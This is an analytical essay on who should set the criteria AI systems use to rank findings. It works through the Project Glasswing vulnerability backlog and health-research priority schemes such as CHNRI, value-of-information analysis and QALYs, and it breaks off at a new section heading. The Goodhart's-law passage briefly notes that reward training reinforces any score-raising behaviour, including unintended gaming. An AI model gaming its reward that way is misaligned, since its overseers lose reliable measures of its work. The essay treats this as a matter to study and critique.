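# Who should set the criteria AI systems use to triage and prioritize discoveries

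## What it means to triage discoveries, and where criteria enter

Triage means deciding which cases get scarce attention first, which get it later and which never get it. It is a medical term, but researchers also triage findings, which are results, flaws, hypotheses or candidates that someone could check or act on. AI systems now produce findings faster than people can check them, so something has to rank them. Any ranking depends on criteria, which are the properties used to compare findings, such as harm prevented or chance of success, and on weights, which set how much each criterion counts.

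Software security has an unusually well-documented backlog. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. It is a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text that can write prose and computer code. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The bottleneck was now checking and reporting flaws and writing repairs ("patches"), rather than finding them.

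Outsiders cannot follow those ten thousand any further because, as the German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, whatever partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products stays out of the public record. The stage-by-stage counts come from a separate effort, Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic published the May counts for severe flaws, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the May counts for all severities, and Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the November counts.

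| Stage | 22 May, high or critical only | 22 May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 6,202 (model's own rating) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,094 (real, and high or critical) | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The rows are not strictly nested, because Anthropic sends some reports straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. By November these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. Subtracting the reviewed candidates from the total still shows how the backlog grew, from 21,119 candidates without outside review in May to 31,590 in November. Reviewers worked through about 4,500 findings in that time, while Anthropic's models added about 15,000. More reviewers would help, but maintainers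 had a backlog too, and some had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

The figure of about 26,000 findings reported by the trade site Dark Reading comes from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. In early September, Garrity counted 26,153 findings but only 202 fixes (0.8%) in Anthropic's itemised ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. Even on the dashboard's count, fewer than one in fifty of these candidate findings had led to a known patch. The two sources still differed in November, when the ledger listed 217 fixes and the dashboard 629. In May, Anthropic had attributed the low number partly to timing, because maintainers then had 90 days before details became public. That explanation is weaker now. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, only about two in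 five of those flaws would have a fix more than five months later, without adjusting for duplicates and silent repairs.

### One finding, from candidate to action

One flaw the model found was in Temporal Server, a program companies use to run long chains of automated tasks. Several teams can share one installation, each in its own "namespace", and the flaw let someone in one namespace interfere with tasks in another. The model rated the flaw Critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, which is Low. Help Net Security reported that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential, and could then reach only tasks whose identity they knew.

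Someone had to decide that Temporal was worth scanning before there was a finding to rate. Anthropic has since set out its criteria for a related service, in which maintainers can volunteer their projects for scans. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* lists exposure to remote attack, the number of users and dependent projects, and how critical the software is and to which sectors. Brand-new projects do not usually qualify. Counting users favours popular software, although the sector criterion can favour a little-used program in a power station. Anthropic makes a "holistic determination", so whoever reads the application decides how much weight each criterion gets.

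Within a project, the model makes some of the triage decisions. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain "interesting" bugs, and the search starts with the highest-ranked files. A fresh copy of the model then reads each bug report and has to confirm that it is "real and interesting". The stated purpose is to drop flaws that are technically valid but affect one user in a million in some obscure situation. This rule is defensible, but it gives the number of people at risk more weight than how badly any one of them would be harmed. The instruction also leaves the model to work out what "interesting" means.

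What counts as a finding is a choice. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis the model produced, so the figure of 37,966 candidates is a count of suspicions. In November the company stopped counting reports that turned out to duplicate its own earlier ones, and three of its totals fell.

The model's severity rating then determines which candidates people review. As of May, the model had rated 27% of its candidates high or critical. If the two May columns in the table cover the same reviews, people had looked at about 28% of that group and fewer than 1% of the rest. They therefore had almost no chance of noticing when the model wrongly rated a flaw as minor.

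So the quality of the ratings matters, and later evidence on it is less favorable. Carlini and colleagues found in April that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, 1,752 findings rated severe had been reviewed, and only 62% had held up as both real and severe. Garrity then compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' on findings that both had rated. The model put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. These are selected samples, since most findings have no maintainer's rating, but the direction is consistent. As the Temporal case suggests, the likely reason is that severity depends on how people deploy a program and whom they already trust, and little of that is visible in the source code.

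Then there is the time horizon. Once a maintainer has the report a clock starts, and when it runs out the finder publishes the details. Two organisations reset their clocks in the same week of November 2026, both because AI makes it likelier that an attacker will find the same bug independently. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the others, from January 2027. Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, whatever the severity. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, gives the reason: severity affects the damage to users, not the chance that attackers discover the flaw. Expected harm is the product of the two,

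expected harm = chance of attack × damage if attacked,

and severity tells you only about the second factor. Anthropic lets damage shorten the deadline and Google does not. Better data on how often attackers rediscover bugs would narrow this disagreement without ending it, because a deadline also settles how much hurry a volunteer maintainer owes to strangers.

Last, somebody has to set a cut-off below which findings wait indefinitely. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, explains that the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt, because a false alarm wastes an hour, while dismissing a real flaw loses the bug and perhaps the goodwill of the person who reported it. That worked while plausible but wrong reports were rare. Microsoft now receives around 10,000 reports a month, by the figures Ellis relays, and 24% need no fix. At an hour or more each,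 those take at least 2,400 hours a month, or the time of roughly fifteen full-time engineers. Raising the cut-off would save those hours, but the harm it would do is hard to foresee. Cloudflare, one of the Glasswing partners, found that Mythos Preview could chain low-severity bugs, of the kind that usually sit in a backlog, into one severe attack, a risk that is missed when each finding is judged separately.

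### Ground truth, proxies and Goodhart's law

The Temporal flaw was hard to rate for a reason that also applies outside software. Developers train language models partly through reward. The model produces an answer, a scoring procedure assigns it a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on where the score comes from. Scoring is easiest when there is ground truth, an answer known independently of the model being judged.

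Memory errors come close to that. A tool called AddressSanitizer checks a running program for illegal reads and writes, which shows whether such a bug is real. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model had found in Firefox, all 112 were real. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory bugs partly because they are easy to check, so ease of verification had already begun to influence what the model searched for. Temporal's flaw was in its permissions, and no tool can detect that a permission is too generous unless someone has specified who should have it.

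Severity has no ground truth of this kind. The dashboard lists up to three ratings for a finding, from the model, the outside firm and the maintainer, with no higher standard for deciding which is correct. People in this position use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Anthropic describes its count of confirmed flaws as only "one proxy for impact" and considers patches a more reliable one, though slow to arrive. The confirmed count includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, so the confirmation rate, 94.2% in November, could rise without making anyone safer.

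VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions that rate because maintainers of the download tool curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since those reports came through the volunteer service, which skips human review by design, whereas the 94.2% rate covers findings that outside firms had examined. The curl result does show how much work falls on maintainers when reports skip that review.

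Goodhart's law, as usually stated, holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. It comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when the authorities relied on them for control. The software vendors that Silvanovich consulted feared that deadlines for fixing bugs would have this effect. The time a vendor takes to fix bugs is a fair sign of how well it looks after its users, as long as nobody enforces a limit on it. If the bugs one team reports have a hard deadline, a vendor can meet it by moving those bugs ahead of worse ones from elsewhere, which improves the measured time but leaves users less safe. Vendors have an obvious interest in longer deadlines, but Project Zero did shorten its own in steps. Training by reward applies the same pressure far more thoroughly, since it strengthens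 whatever raises the score, including behaviour that nobody intended.

### Carrying out a task and setting the agenda

So far, AI in science has mostly done what the philosopher Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, calls execution-level work. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. People had already decided that protein shapes were worth knowing, and why, but lacked the time to work them all out by experiment. Agenda-setting, by contrast, means deciding which questions are worth pursuing. Khosrowi's examples of this include SciMuse, which proposes research ideas. Heads of research groups at Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,400 of its suggestions and gave nearly a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. Khosrowi grants that it is still unclear whether scientists will adopt such systems, and worries that their predictions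 could steer research as well as describe it.

In Glasswing, the model helped set the agenda, although the instruction, which amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program," makes its work look like plain execution. Setting the agenda covers at least three decisions. The first is the research area. People at Anthropic chose software security, and as far as the published accounts show, no model had a say. The second is the specific question, and people and the model together settled which file to search and for what sort of bug. The third is which outputs anyone sees or acts on. The model did the first and largest part of that sorting, using its sense of "interesting" and its severity ratings.

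With more than 31,000 unreviewed candidates, choosing which to show largely determines what people find out. When a system produces only twenty results a month, the choice is a clerical matter, because someone can read them all. A model that chooses among thousands of candidates can therefore have considerable influence over a research agenda without choosing a topic.

### Which criteria, and whose

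Two questions run through all of this. Which criteria are good ones? And who has the authority to choose them?

Even if Anthropic found a severity score that every expert accepted, someone would still have to decide whether severity should shorten a deadline, how many obscure users equal one hospital, and when an overworked volunteer may say no. Silvanovich observes that vendors who rank bugs by severity are deciding which risks their users will run. Even if a vendor does this well, its users bear the risk, and usually nobody has asked them.

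Having the authority to set a criterion doesn't make the criterion good. Temporal's maintainers had the right to rate a flaw in their own software, and their reasons look sound, but another project's maintainers could have the same right and rate carelessly. Authority over the rest of the path mostly belongs to whoever built it. Anthropic picks the projects, writes the prompts, sets its own deadlines and reserves the power to adjust its acceptance criteria. Carlini and colleagues promised that the company would announce any change to its human-review requirements before making it, but this gives outsiders no power to stop a change.

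## How priority-setting schemes turn criteria into a ranking

Anthropic's "holistic determination" leaves the weight of each criterion to the unwritten judgment of whoever reads the application. Health researchers and charities have spent about twenty years trying to write their weights down. Weights can decide a ranking even when everyone agrees about the findings.

Suppose a funder scores three findings from 0 to 1 on harm prevented, chance of success and equity (how far the benefits reach people who are worse off). For each finding, the funder multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results.

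| Finding | Harm prevented | Chance of success | Equity | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Total, weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With the same scores, equal weights rank the three findings Z, Y, X, the second set of weights reverses that order, and the third puts Y first. The weights don't have to be extreme to change the ranking. X and Z have the same chance of success, so only harm and equity separate them, and X overtakes Z once harm prevented counts for more than one and two-thirds times as much as equity. Equal weights are also a choice, since they count a point of harm prevented the same as a point of equity. The choice of weights can change the order of any two findings unless one beats the other on every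 criterion.

### The CHNRI method

In health research, the most widely used way of producing such scores is the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Igor Rudan, a global health researcher, led its development in 2005 and 2006. Rudan, who is also the method's chief defender, reports in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (2025) that more than 200 published exercises have used it.

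The organisers of a priority-setting exercise, ideally together with funders, first define its context: the place, the population, the diseases, how much risk is acceptable and when the research should produce benefits. They also choose the criteria. The five standard criteria are whether research can answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective intervention, whether people could deliver and afford that intervention, the most disease it could remove, and how it would affect equity.

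Dozens of experts then propose research questions, and the organisers merge duplicates until they have a list of perhaps 100 to 200. The same experts judge every question on every criterion. "Yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "unsure" as 0.5, and people who don't know enough leave a blank. The average of the answers, ignoring blanks, is the question's score on that criterion, which Rudan calls the experts' "collective optimism". The priority score is the weighted mean of the five:

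priority score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅),

where each s is a criterion score and each w its weight. The design reserves the weights for people outside the expert group, such as funders, patients or members of the public. Organisers who skip that step use equal weights.

The organisers also report how far the scorers agreed, because a score of 0.5 could mean that everyone was unsure or that half said yes and half said no. The original measure is the share of scorers who gave the most common answer, averaged over the criteria. It is 1 if everyone was unsure and 0.5 if the scorers split evenly between yes and no, but it is also 0.5 if they split 50–25–25 over the three options. A newer version distinguishes these two splits by using entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. It gives 0.5 for the 50–50 split and about 0.35 for the 50–25–25 split, on a scale from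 one-third (answers spread evenly over all three options) to 1 (unanimity).

### An exercise in Bangladesh

Sayeed, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Setting stakeholder-led research priorities for advancing Sexual and Reproductive Health and Rights*, ran the whole procedure for one country. They invited over 700 experts, and 76 of them sent in 454 questions. Some themes had too few questions, so the organisers added 40 from an earlier exercise, then merged and cut the combined list to 197. In the second round, 155 people scored the questions, with 59 to 70 people scoring each theme.

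To get the weights, 94 experts ranked the five criteria from 1 (most important) to 5. If the group had no preference, every criterion would average 3, so a criterion's weight is 3 divided by its actual average rank. Effectiveness averaged 2.49, for a weight of about 1.2. Deliverability got 1.11, answerability 1.01, reduction of disease 0.91 and equity 0.85. (The paper's table of weights swaps two pairs of these, but its published scores fit the values given here.)

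The top-ranked question was about reducing stigma and discrimination against "key populations", a group that includes sex workers and people who inject drugs. Its five scores ranged from 0.913 to 0.971, giving it a priority score of about 0.945. The lowest priority score among the 197 questions was 0.623, and the median was 0.848. Scores near the top are close together, with only 0.003 separating the fifth question from the ninth.

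The weights made little difference. With equal weights, the top three would be the same, and a question on the health effects of adolescent pregnancy, which did poorly on equity, would drop from fifth to about eighth. Averaging the rankings of 94 people pulls every weight towards 1, and most questions near the top did well on all five criteria. A reversal like the one among X, Y and Z is therefore unlikely under this procedure. Whether that is reassuring depends on whose preferences were averaged. Here the invited experts, about four-fifths of whom were researchers, set the weights and valued equity least, although the method is meant to use the preferences of wider society.

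Sayeed and colleagues also note that 16 of their top 20 questions were among the top 20 for agreement. This overlap is limited as an independent check, because a question can't average 0.94 unless nearly everyone said yes to it. Agreement is more informative for questions in the middle of the list.

### What CHNRI settles and what it leaves open

The method leaves a useful record, since anyone with the criterion scores can apply different weights and see how the ranking changes. But the organisers still choose the criteria, the time horizon, whom to invite and which questions count as duplicates. Rudan reports that only about a third of the first 50 exercises kept the standard five criteria, and one used 13. Most used a ten-year horizon, which favoured research on delivering existing treatments, while longer horizons gave more priority to basic research.

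According to Rudan, reviewers of CHNRI papers tend to complain that the list of questions is incomplete, that other experts would have ranked the questions differently, and that cliques among the scorers may have biased the result. The main reply comes from simulations that drew increasingly large samples of scorers from completed exercises. Once a sample included about 45 to 55 knowledgeable people, adding more no longer changed the ranking significantly.

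That addresses how many scorers there are but not who they are, since the extra scorers came from the same pools. *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* (Ahn, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 34 scorers, half from richer and half from poorer countries. Those from poorer countries ranked second the question of what traditional healers contribute against diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, which was missing from the other half's top ten. Groups of 17 are small, so some of the difference may be noise. Still, Song, Jiang and colleagues found a similar divide among 51 scorers in *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health*, with one side favoring infectious disease and fair access to diagnosis and the other favoring infrastructure and climate analysis. Ahn and colleagues also acknowledge a possible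 bias because all 34 of their scorers were specialists in traditional medicine. Such a panel is well placed to rank studies of herbal remedies against each other, but not to judge whether herbal remedies deserve the funding.

Rudan defends leaving the scoring to experts with another experiment. About 200 people from one field answered questions that had a correct number for an answer. As a group they came close within their own specialty, did less well on general knowledge and failed in someone else's specialty. This is a decent argument for letting experts judge whether a study is feasible. It is weaker for equity, where the scorers may disagree about what would count as an improvement. (The James Lind Alliance, a British scheme, has patients and clinicians choose the questions together.)

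Rudan cites one of the few attempts to find out whether the rankings do any good. Eight years after a 2014 exercise ranked priorities for newborn health, researchers at the World Health Organization checked what had become of the top 20. Uptake was high for eight, moderate for eleven and low for one. It's hard to know how much of this uptake the exercise caused without the same figures for questions that ranked low.

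### Language models as scorers

Scoring 197 questions on five criteria takes nearly a thousand judgements per person. Giving the job to a language model would save time, but CHNRI researchers have mostly tried using models in other ways. Ahn and colleagues asked three models to write their own top-ten lists, which were broader and vaguer than the experts' list, but they didn't ask the models to score the experts' questions.

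The largest direct test is *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). Thelwall, Pride and colleagues had six models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils and compared the results with the original scores. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Compared with | Best model and one human | Two humans |
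|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Members of the funding panel | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model matched reviewers' scores almost as well as another reviewer would, mainly because reviewers agree with each other so little. It did much worse at matching the panel's scores, but panel members may agree partly because they had read the same reviews before scoring, which the model had not. The models also saw only two sections of each application. They had to run offline in a closed system for confidentiality, and the researchers used only small and medium-sized models because the largest ones need expensive equipment. Current leading models might do better.

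The numbers don't show what the models were responding to. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that, on old Swedish medical proposals, models did about as well with the title and summary as with the full text. It concludes that the scores are pattern-based guesses and not evaluations "in any meaningful sense". Thelwall and colleagues suggest that such guesses could still help weed out hopeless applications. They say the funder La Caixa already uses models this way, with people checking the rejections. The risk of a wrong rejection is greater for an unusual proposal, whose summary doesn't resemble those of past successes.

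Overall correlations can also hide large differences between criteria. *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*, from March 2026, compares a model with experts one criterion at a time. The rank correlation was 0.845 for mortality but 0.037 for disease modification, which is almost no agreement. It is hard to predict which criteria will have low correlations, since the figure was 0.737 for how patients take a drug and 0.045 for how often they take it. Anyone who averages the criteria into one score, as CHNRI does, would mix good judgements with poor ones without noticing.

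Models seem to do better at recognising what has already succeeded. In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten professors and 30 copies of one model, each with a different invented background, vote on recent breakthroughs in AI and on questions for the coming year. The two groups' votes were much closer on the breakthroughs than on the questions. A question about common standards for evaluating AI got seven votes from the professors and none from the copies. The organisers also chose weights for the voters, counting each professor's vote seven times as much as a copy's in the final tally, which gave the professors 70% of the voting power.

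A model's scores may also be least useful where experts are divided. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found that models roughly reproduced the experts' order but leaned towards approving everything. The models therefore couldn't reliably tell agreed items from contested ones, which is what CHNRI's agreement measure is designed to do.

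### Value of information

CHNRI scorers rate how promising a question is, but they don't have to say what anyone would do differently with the answer. Value-of-information analysis, a method from decision theory that is well established in health economics, starts from the decision the research would inform. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, recommend it over the usual reliance on consensus, which they consider opaque and open to pressure from interest groups. The criticism about opacity doesn't fit CHNRI well because its scores are published, but any panel could be open to such pressure.

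The basic formula is

value of full information = expected value of the best choice under full knowledge − expected value of the best choice now.

In symbols this is E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)], where d is the choice, θ is the unknown facts, U is the benefit, E averages over the possible values of θ, and max means picking the best d. The two terms differ only in whether you choose d after learning θ (the first term) or before (the second).

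Suppose a health service can adopt a new treatment or reject it. Adopting it gains 100 or loses 60, with equal chance, and rejecting it gives 0. On present knowledge, adopting is worth 20 on average (half of 100 minus half of 60), so the service should adopt. If it could first find out which outcome would occur, it would adopt in the good case and reject in the bad one, for an average of 50, so the information is worth 50 minus 20, or 30.

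Research into the question is worth at most that 30, because real studies are fallible. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, the service should adopt after a good result and reject after a bad one. This comes to 34 on average, so the study is worth 14. If a study is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the service would adopt whatever the study found. Adopting would be worth 4 even after a bad result. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of full information from that of partial information, which is about one unknown, and sample information, which a particular dataset would supply.

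A CHNRI panel could easily miss that zero, since the question might still be answerable, important and fair. Likewise, in the Glasswing backlog, checking a candidate flaw is worth most where the result could change what a maintainer does, which won't always be where the model's severity rating is highest.

People using the analysis have to supply the options, the probabilities and the stakes themselves, and write them down. What counts as "benefit" depends on the problem, as the guide says, and in health it usually involves quality-adjusted life years. Analysts also have to multiply the value per patient by the number of patients and the years over which the answer will stay useful. *A lesson in business*, which evaluates a scheme to get office workers moving, counts one year. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients* counts five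 years and *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* counts ten, and both discount later years. Going from one year to ten can make resolving the same uncertainty look almost ten times as valuable. Somebody also has to decide when the value is too small to bother with, which *A feasibility study incorporating a pilot randomised controlled trial of oral feeding* describes as "a judgement".

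A more basic limit is that the method requires a decision to analyze. Few alternatives do better when the choice is between two treatments, but much research, including many hypotheses that AI systems now produce, is several steps away from any decision. To apply the method to basic research, the analyst would first have to invent a decision.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The third scheme compares whole problems, such as malaria and factory farming. The funder Coefficient Giving devised it, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours worked out a quantitative version. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

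good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar).

The first factor is importance, or how good it would be to solve the whole problem. The second is tractability, or the share of the problem that would go away if people doubled the resources spent on it. The third is neglectedness, which is higher when people already spend less on the problem. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar, because the intermediate units cancel. Suppose curing a disease would save a million years of healthy life, doubling the budget would achieve a tenth of that, and the budget is $10 million. Then an extra $10 million buys about 100,000 years, or one year for every $100.

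When a scheme multiplies its criteria, one very low score can put a project at the bottom of the ranking. Ageing causes a huge amount of ill health and few people work on it directly, but if nothing can be done about it, the product is zero. Averaging allows high scores on other criteria to make up for a low one. Under CHNRI with equal weights, a question that nobody could answer would still score 0.8 if it were perfect on the other four criteria, well above the median of 0.649 in Ahn and colleagues' exercise. Organisers can prevent this by setting a minimum score on each criterion, an option that *Ideometrics* describes.

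The choice between adding and multiplying scores also affects how X, Y and Z rank. If "harm prevented" means the harm a finding would prevent if it worked, multiplying it by the chance of success gives the expected harm prevented. X and Y then tie at 0.45, while Z, which ranked first under equal weights, comes last with 0.30. Multiplying by equity as well puts Z first again.

Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale where two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding these scores is the same as multiplying the underlying numbers, so double counting multiplies the error. A neglected problem scores well on neglectedness, but it may also look more important, because neglect has left so much of it unsolved, and more tractable, because nobody has tried the obvious approaches. If each impression adds two points, a tenfold advantage becomes a thousandfold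 one. The precise definitions are meant to prevent this. Tractability, for instance, is defined by the effect of doubling resources, whatever their current level, so a small budget should count only once.

Multiplying ratings also multiplies their errors. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, models and experts rated the severity, frequency and difficulty of detection of 79 ways a process could fail. The risk score is the product of these three ratings. The models' ratings were nearly twice the experts' for severity and difficulty of detection, and slightly lower for frequency. Their average risk score was three times the experts'.

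The best defence of such rough scoring is that the differences between problems are often larger than the errors in their scores. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. That is a ratio of at least 3,000, which a threefold error elsewhere in the scoring won't cancel. But the argument assumes that extra money achieves more where budgets are small. This is true if people take the best opportunities first, so that later money achieves less. If a field needs a minimum of staff and equipment before it achieves anything, the first dollar may do very little. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, and that neglect is a good sign only when others have neglected the problem for bad reasons.

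Whoever does the scoring also draws the boundaries of each problem, and 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can exploit this. "Malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of it. Combining the importance of the broad problem with the budget of the narrow one inflates the result further. Scoring also requires converting between kinds of good. In one row of the scoring table, cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points is equal to saving ten million years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and says its reasons for them are hard to make explicit.

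## What the dispute over QALYs shows about choosing a unit of benefit

80,000 Hours had very little basis for how it traded extinction risk against years of healthy life. Health economists have an easier problem, because they compare only health benefits, but they have still been arguing about it for forty years. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life multiplied by a weight for its health-related quality, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state no better than being dead. Beckstead and Ord write in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* that blindness often gets a weight of 0.5, so twenty years of life without sight count as 10 QALYs, the same as ten years in full health.

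The benefit of a treatment is the number of QALYs a patient can expect with it, minus the number without it. A health service that wants the most health for its money starts with the treatments that cost least per QALY. Using the same unit for every treatment lets it compare a hip replacement with kidney dialysis, but first somebody has to say how bad each condition is.

### Where the quality weights come from

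Most British weights start with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients report how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version offers three answers for each, which makes 243 possible health states, and the newer one offers five, which makes 3,125. A "value set" then gives every state a weight.

To build a value set, researchers usually ask people to imagine living in some of these states. In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks how many years in full health a person thinks are as good as ten years in the state. If the answer is six, the weight is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. If the person finds the two options equally good when the treatment has a 60% chance of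 success, the weight is again 0.6. The two methods don't always give the same weight, partly because people who dislike risk will refuse gambles when they might accept the equivalent trade of years.

Some people say they would rather die at once than live in a certain state. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) explains how such a state gets a negative weight. Suppose someone is indifferent between five years in full health and ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state. Then 5 = 10 + 10w, so the state's weight, w, is −0.5. The method allows much lower weights, so researchers usually impose a floor of −1, which Schneider calls rather arbitrary.

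The newest British weights come from *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), for which 1,200 adults each valued ten states by time trade-off. Together they valued 102 states, and a statistical model supplied the weights for the other 3,000 or so.

### The public's answers or the patients'

Most countries ask the general public to value health states, but researchers in Sweden asked about 45,000 people to value the health they actually had. The results are very different. The 2018 figure comes from *Valuing health-related quality of life* and the Swedish one from Schneider.

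| Value set | Whose answers | Weight of the worst state |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1990s, three levels | General public | −0.594 |
| Sweden, three levels | People valuing their own health | 0.34 |
| England, 2018, five levels | General public | −0.285 |
| UK, 2026, five levels | General public | −0.567 |

In the 1990s set, 84 of the 243 health states were rated worse than dead. Schneider estimates that about 1.5% of adults in England live in one of those 84 states. In the Swedish set, no state was rated worse than dead.

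One reason for the gap is that people who imagine losing their mobility think about the loss and overlook what would stay the same in their lives. Another is that people who have lost it have had time to adapt. Some economists distrust patients' answers because someone who has adapted by learning to expect little may understate how much a cure would help. The usual argument for asking the public is that citizens should have a say in how a publicly funded service spends its money.

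Schneider replies that nobody asked the interviewees how to choose between patients. They were asked about their own lives, and someone who would rather die than be confined to bed may be horrified to learn that their answer counted against treating people who are. In a different method, the person trade-off, people do choose between groups of patients. I expect few economists would treat the two questions as interchangeable, but the standard weights depend on doing so.

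Using patients' answers would also disadvantage patients in one way, because raising the weight of any condition makes relieving it count for less, even though it makes keeping people with the condition alive count for more. With the Swedish weights, an extra year in the worst state counts as a gain of 0.34, while the old British weights counted it as a loss of 0.594. But curing someone in that state gains only 0.66 a year with the Swedish weights, compared with 1.594 with the British ones.

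The public's opinion also isn't fixed. The worst health state scored twice as bad in the 2026 set as in the 2018 set, though the method was similar. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for the health service in England, had refused to use the 2018 set after independent reviewers questioned its data and modelling.

### Ten years at 0.6

Suppose two people will die without treatment and a hospital can treat only one of them. Either would live ten more years, one in full health and the other with a disability that gives each year a weight of 0.6. Treating the first gains 10 QALYs and treating the second gains 6, so the first has priority, however much both want to live. In *QALYfying the value of life*, Harris (1987) called this "double jeopardy" because people who already have the misfortune of a disability are then given low priority for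 life-saving care as a result of it.

Harris had no objection to using QALYs to choose between treatments for one patient, but argued that it was a mistake to extend this to choices between patients. If I would prefer a shorter, healthier life for myself over a longer one with years of discomfort, that doesn't commit me to the view that you should live and I should die because your years would be healthier.

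Harris argues that a life matters mainly to the person living it, so each life counts for one and a health service should save as many lives as it can, whatever their length. In his example, six patients would each gain one year from treatment. A seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation costs as much as treating five of the others. Maximising QALYs would mean treating George, because he would gain seven years and the five would gain five between them. Harris thinks this gives no value to the lives of the people who die.

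The blog post *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) points out that counting lives would prioritize postponing the deaths of two 90-year-olds by a month over giving a teenager decades more life. Harris says that a few more hours or days may not be worth having, but leaves that judgment to the patient, and a 90-year-old may well want the month.

In *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995) defended QALYs against the objection. Their best-known reply borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. If you had an equal chance of being either of the two patients above, you would have a 50% chance of survival whether the hospital used QALYs or tossed a coin. Your expected gain would be 5 with QALYs (half of 10) and 4 with the coin (half of 8, the average of 10 and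 6). Harris answered that a random method at least leaves everyone eligible to survive. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues replied in *Another peep behind the veil* that a 100% chance of a 50% chance is still a 50% chance.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figures of 5 and 4 already use the disputed weights. The veil of ignorance also replaces a choice between people with a choice for oneself, a step Harris rejected. And a person who is already disabled knows their own outcome, which the veil treats as unknown.

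In *Qalys*, Broome (1993) makes a more modest defence, that QALYs measure benefit and can't be expected to cover fairness, which is a separate matter. I find this the most convincing defence of the unit, but it doesn't justify ranking by cost per QALY unless someone also assesses fairness.

### Counting every added year equally

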